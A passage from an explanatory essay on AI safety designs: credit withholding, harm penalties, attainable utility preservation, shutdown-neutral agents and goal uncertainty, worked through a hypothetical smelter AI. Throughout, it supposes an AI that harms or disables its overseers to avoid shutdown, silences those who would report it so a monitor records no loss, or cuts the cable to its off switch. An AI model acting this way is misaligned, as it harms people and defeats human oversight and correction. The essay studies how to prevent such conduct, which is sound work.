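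Recklessness and the incentive to remove people therefore need different remedies, but each remedy helps the other. Withholding credit cuts the penalty for harm needed to protect the crew from 25 to 7, and the penalty makes up for mistakes in withholding credit. Suppose the designers miss 5 of the 18 units, so that the AI counts the hot run as 87. Without a penalty, it would give up as many as 5 units to close the damper. With a penalty of 8, it would prefer the crew to stay well, but keeping the furnace cool when the cool run yields 75 would require a penalty above 12.

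### Scoring a plan as if the crew stayed well

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) works out how to withhold credit, using causal diagrams like the one drawn earlier for the smelter. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to damage it by acting on it deliberately, as with a person's political beliefs. The designers cut every path in the diagram that leads from the AI's action through the delicate part to the AI's reward, instead of writing a reward for that part.

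To do this, they choose a default action and forecast how the delicate part would develop if the AI took it. They then score every other action as if the delicate part had developed the same way. In the smelter, the crew's health is the delicate part and a cool run is a natural default. The crew stay well during a cool run, so the AI scores a hot run as if they stayed well, which gives 82. The instrumental control incentive disappears because nothing the AI does to the crew can change its score.

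Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way.

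The researchers generally want this flexibility, but it could cause trouble in a smelter that runs successive batches. Suppose the cool run yields 75 on Monday, so the AI runs hot and the crew collapse as a side effect. On Tuesday the cool run yields 90. If the designers update the forecast to start from the crew's actual condition, the AI now counts a hot run as 100 and chooses it, whereas with a healthy crew it would have run cool. The AI never aimed to disable the crew, but it benefits from having done so. The smoke from Tuesday's hot run may also make the village downwind ill.

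Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. The AI can injure a crew breathing furnace fumes just by making metal, so the crew is not stable.

One of the researchers' experiments shows the same problem. They simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Proving that something is stable remains an open problem, and the researchers expect stability to be a matter of degree.

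The method also removes reasons to protect people. An ordinary AI has a slight reason to keep its crew healthy if they catch enough furnace faults. An AI that scores every plan as if the crew were healthy has neither that reason nor the incentive to remove them.

The method is also difficult to apply in practice. Someone must draw the diagram and decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues consider a complicated ethical decision. Experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effects once they extend beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. For the smelter, designers would have to estimate what the unconscious crew would have done if they had stayed well.

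### Putting a price on harm

Withholding credit doesn't protect people from side effects, so the designers may also have to penalise harm. *RLVP* (2026) tests one way to do this with language-model agents. Training rewards them for the outcome and separately penalises them for breaking rules, such as by repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone learned to do the work but broke the rules, while agents trained with the penalty also succeeded and almost never broke them. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold.

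These results are less informative about harms that help an agent. Breaking a rule was not supposed to be what made a task succeed, so in the smelter's terms, the removal benefit was close to zero. The model in the harder test also rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty, so that test can't show whether the penalty would still work when harm was the way to succeed.

A large enough gain can also outweigh a fixed penalty for harm, as happened when the smelter grew tenfold. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) therefore puts limiting harm ahead of the task. The AI discards every plan that would harm people unacceptably, then uses its own goal to choose among the rest. The paper contrasts this with work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which the task comes first and the agent reduces side effects only if it loses no more than a fixed amount of performance. If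 the smelter AI could lose at most 5 units, it would have to make at least 95 and would reject a cool run of 90. If limiting harm came first, it would accept a cool run of 75, or even 10.

But any furnace carries some risk, so the designers have to decide how much is acceptable. Among the acceptable plans, the benefit of removing people can still determine which one the AI chooses. Neither a limit on harm nor a penalty for it would stop the AI from sending the crew to a safety briefing, which would benefit the AI as much as poisoning them.

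### Penalising changes in what the AI could do

Some designs penalise large effects in general instead of listing harms. The best known is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020. The designers give the agent a set of extra goals and measure how well it could achieve each of them. Any action that changes these abilities incurs a penalty. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it out, the agent maximises

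reward − λ × (total change in abilities ÷ scale)

Here the change is measured against a baseline action, such as doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Both gains and losses in ability count.

This makes the penalty sensitive to power. Suppose one of the extra goals is to make glass in the same furnace, and the crew has a 0.3 chance of stopping any run. A glass run yields 50 units, or 20 if the crew stops it, so its expected value is 41. If the crew is unconscious, the expected value is 50. Their collapse therefore changes the AI's ability to make glass by 9 units. Leaving aside scale and other goals, the penalty would be 18 with a λ of 2, which cancels the benefit of removing the crew.

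However, the penalty would not cover everyone. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. If smoke makes the villagers ill, the AI can still make just as much glass, so the penalty is zero. The penalty for harming a crew who object only to hot runs is also zero if glass needs only a cool furnace. The design is therefore better at detecting the loss of an existing obstacle than injuries to people in general.

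The choice of baseline matters too. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) notes that comparing the world with its starting state can penalise an agent for changes it didn't cause. The smelter AI might be penalised when the crew go home at the end of their shift. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so inaction is never penalised. But then an AI whose crew have already collapsed isn't penalised for leaving the fan off.

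Overman and Bayati address another weakness of the original design, which offers no principled way to choose λ. They replace the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and adjust λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the action turned out. The target is the average loss that the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to the target or below. They report that weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a modified set of programming tasks. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward.

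The proof assumes that somebody observes the loss. With η at 0.1 and a target of 0.05, a reported disaster raises λ by 0.095. If the AI poisons its crew and incapacitates everyone who would have reported it, the system records no loss and lowers λ by 0.005, which makes the AI slightly less cautious. A guarantee about average loss also gives little protection against a single catastrophe.

Heitzig and Potham measure people's options instead of the AI's in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their measure roughly counts the goals a person could achieve. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power, because 2³ = 8, and someone who can't affect which outcome occurs has none. The AI is rewarded only for people's power, and it loses the most reward when it takes away a person's last options.

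An AI that aims to give people more options would lose by disabling the crew, even if the crew had no off switch. But it would run the smelter only because metal, or obeying the owners' orders, gave people more options. It also needs a good model of the world and of how people make decisions. Heitzig and Potham illustrate their theory with simple situations and claim only that this objective might be safer than pursuing a utility function directly.

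### Agents that don't care when they are shut down

Another approach keeps the AI's goal but changes its attitude to being switched off. *The shutdown problem* presents an early version of this idea. The paper focuses on motives because ensuring that an AI never has the means to resist would require withholding the tools that make it useful, such as web access and robot limbs.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives with the same number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent prefers more metal to less if it will run for ten steps either way. It has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however much metal each contains, and picks between them at random.

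This is an incomplete preference, which differs from finding two things equally good. In Thornley's example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single scale of utility can represent these preferences. Clark's argument about human override relies on such a scale, and he accepts that the argument doesn't apply to agents like Thornley's.

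Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything to make one length more likely than another. Suppose that stopping the furnace also shuts down the AI, and that closing the damper uses 1 unit of metal. During a hot run, the AI makes 40 units if the crew stop it and 100 if they don't. With the damper closed, it makes 39 or 99. An ordinary maximiser closes the damper because that makes the better outcome much more likely. A neutral agent compares 39 with 40 and 99 with 100, so it leaves the damper open. The proof requires only that the agent gives each length some chance under either option.

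Thornley's argument covers resistance that takes extra resources, and he discusses an exception that closely resembles the smelter. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of its only shutdown button. Building there takes no extra resources, so neutrality gives the AI no reason to build elsewhere. Thornley calls this accidental resistance, since the AI would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. He proposes providing several ways to shut the AI down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance.

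Spare switches work well when they are in different places, but less well when the people who operate them breathe the same air. As in the earlier example of 20 teams, extra teams help little if one harm reaches all of them. Spare switches also do nothing for the people the fumes have already injured.

Neutrality may make an AI more reckless. Suppose a cool run yields 90 units if it finishes and 36 if somebody stops it. A hot run yields more in both cases, so a neutral agent chooses it, even if the crew have respirators and running hot makes a shutdown far more likely. An ordinary maximiser would expect 82 units from the hot run when the crew have respirators, so it would run cool. Because the neutral agent ignores how likely a shutdown is, it won't disable its crew to prevent one, but the threat of a shutdown doesn't deter it either.

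The design also covers only shutdown of the AI itself. If the crew turn off the furnace but the AI stays on, the AI runs for the same length of time, so it gains 18 units from their collapse like any other maximiser.

*Towards shutdownable agents* tests the training method on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers rewarded the models less for choosing the same length repeatedly, then offered them ways to delay shutdown that raised their expected score overall but lowered it for each possible length. Qwen's average probability of delaying shutdown was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which delay was the most likely choice fell from more than half for each model to about 1 per cent for Qwen and none for Llama.

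One of the controls matters more for the smelter because it tested a case where influencing shutdown also raised the score for each length. The trained Qwen model still favoured influencing shutdown in this case, as the theory predicts. The smelter AI faces the same kind of choice whenever a plan that yields more metal also disables the crew. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even in this case, which would be safer in the smelter but shows that it hadn't learned quite what the researchers intended.

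Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent collects coins in a game and can press a button to play for longer. A neutral agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long one offers vastly more coins. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay tax because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be richer for not having paid. Thornley replies to a similar comparison that the reasoning misleads us because we prefer staying out of jail, whereas his agent has no preference between lengths. This answers the charge that the agent is confused, but the agent is still less useful. For example, a neutral smelter AI wouldn't use a unit of metal on a repair whose only benefit was to keep it running.

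### Agents that are unsure what people want

An AI might accept correction more readily if it were uncertain about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea, and Thorstad explains it by asking what an AI should conclude when somebody tries to stop it. If the AI is trying to do what people want but is unsure what that is, the attempt to stop it is evidence that carrying on would be bad.

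Suppose the AI in the smelter wants whatever the owners want. It thinks 70 per cent of hot runs are worth 100 to them and 30 per cent are worth −200, perhaps because of a fault that would ruin the furnace. It can't tell which runs are bad, but the crew can, and they stop those runs, which are then worth 40. With the crew awake, a hot run is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, as before. With the crew unconscious, it is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10. The removal benefit is now −72, so the AI has a strong reason to keep the crew awake.

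This depends on the AI trusting the crew's judgement. Suppose they still stop 30 per cent of runs, but only a share s of those would have been bad. If nobody stopped them, the runs that the crew would have stopped would be worth 100 − 300s on average instead of 40, so the removal benefit is

0.3 × (60 − 300s)

This gives −72 if every shutdown is justified and the original 18 if none is. The sign changes at s = 0.2, so an AI that thinks fewer than one shutdown in five is justified would again be better off without its crew.

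Clark accepts that an AI uncertain about its goal would prefer to defer to people, provided that it judges its own uncertainty correctly and people intervene sensibly. The main objection is that these conditions may not last. An AI that becomes sure of its goal, rightly or wrongly, will regard most shutdowns as mistakes. Thorstad replies that an AI would have to be badly confused about people's wishes, or hardly care about them, to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He adds that anyone who predicts this needs to argue for it. His reply is less helpful when a crew collapses before anyone can give a warning.

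Uncertainty may also make an AI less reckless. An AI unsure of exactly what the owners wanted would probably suspect that they wanted a healthy crew. If it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that they saw the injuries as being as bad as losing 300 units, it would count the injuries as an expected loss of 30 units. That is enough to keep the furnace cool at 75, even with full credit for the crew's absence.

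*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with the kind of preferences that Thornley uses. It models shutdown as a game in which a person tells an AI whether to switch off and gives it information about what the person wants done. The AI's ranking of tasks must not depend on whether it prefers to be on or off, and that preference must not depend on how it ranks tasks. In the smelter, wanting more metal could then never give the AI a reason to want to stay on.

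### Moving the switch out of the fumes

The owners could also leave the AI as it is and move the people who supervise it. Suppose they put the switch in an office upwind, while a few maintenance workers stay near the furnace. The fumes from a hot run would still overcome the workers, but the people in the office could stop the run. If they stop it with probability 0.6, a hot run is worth 64, the same as with a strict crew that the fumes couldn't reach. The AI therefore prefers a cool run, which is worth 75, and nobody gets hurt.

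The same strictness has the opposite effect when the overseers are exposed, because it doubles the benefit of removing them to 36. If the fumes reach the office with probability r, a hot run is worth 64 + 36r. The AI runs cool only if r is below about 0.31, so the office has to be well out of the fumes' reach, though not perfectly safe.

Putting the overseers in a distant office doesn't by itself protect the workers. If the office would stop only 30 per cent of hot runs, the AI values a hot run at 82 and injures the workers, although it gains nothing from their injuries. To deter it, the office would have to stop more than about 42 per cent, which may be difficult for people who can't smell the fumes and have to rely on instruments in the plant.

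Withholding credit would achieve much the same result without moving the crew. Suppose a crew in the control room would stop 60 per cent of hot runs. An AI that scored every plan as if the crew stayed well would score a hot run at 64 and choose the cool one. The owners may still prefer to move the crew to the office, because that doesn't depend on the training having worked.

A distant office also gives the AI something new to attack. If it could cut the cable between the switch and the furnace, it could run hot without interruption, and it would give up as much as 25 units to do so instead of running cool. A penalty for harm wouldn't discourage it from cutting the cable, because that by itself hurts nobody, although a large enough penalty would still make the hot run unattractive. Withholding credit would remove the reason to cut the cable, but only if the designers had included the cable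 along with the crew.
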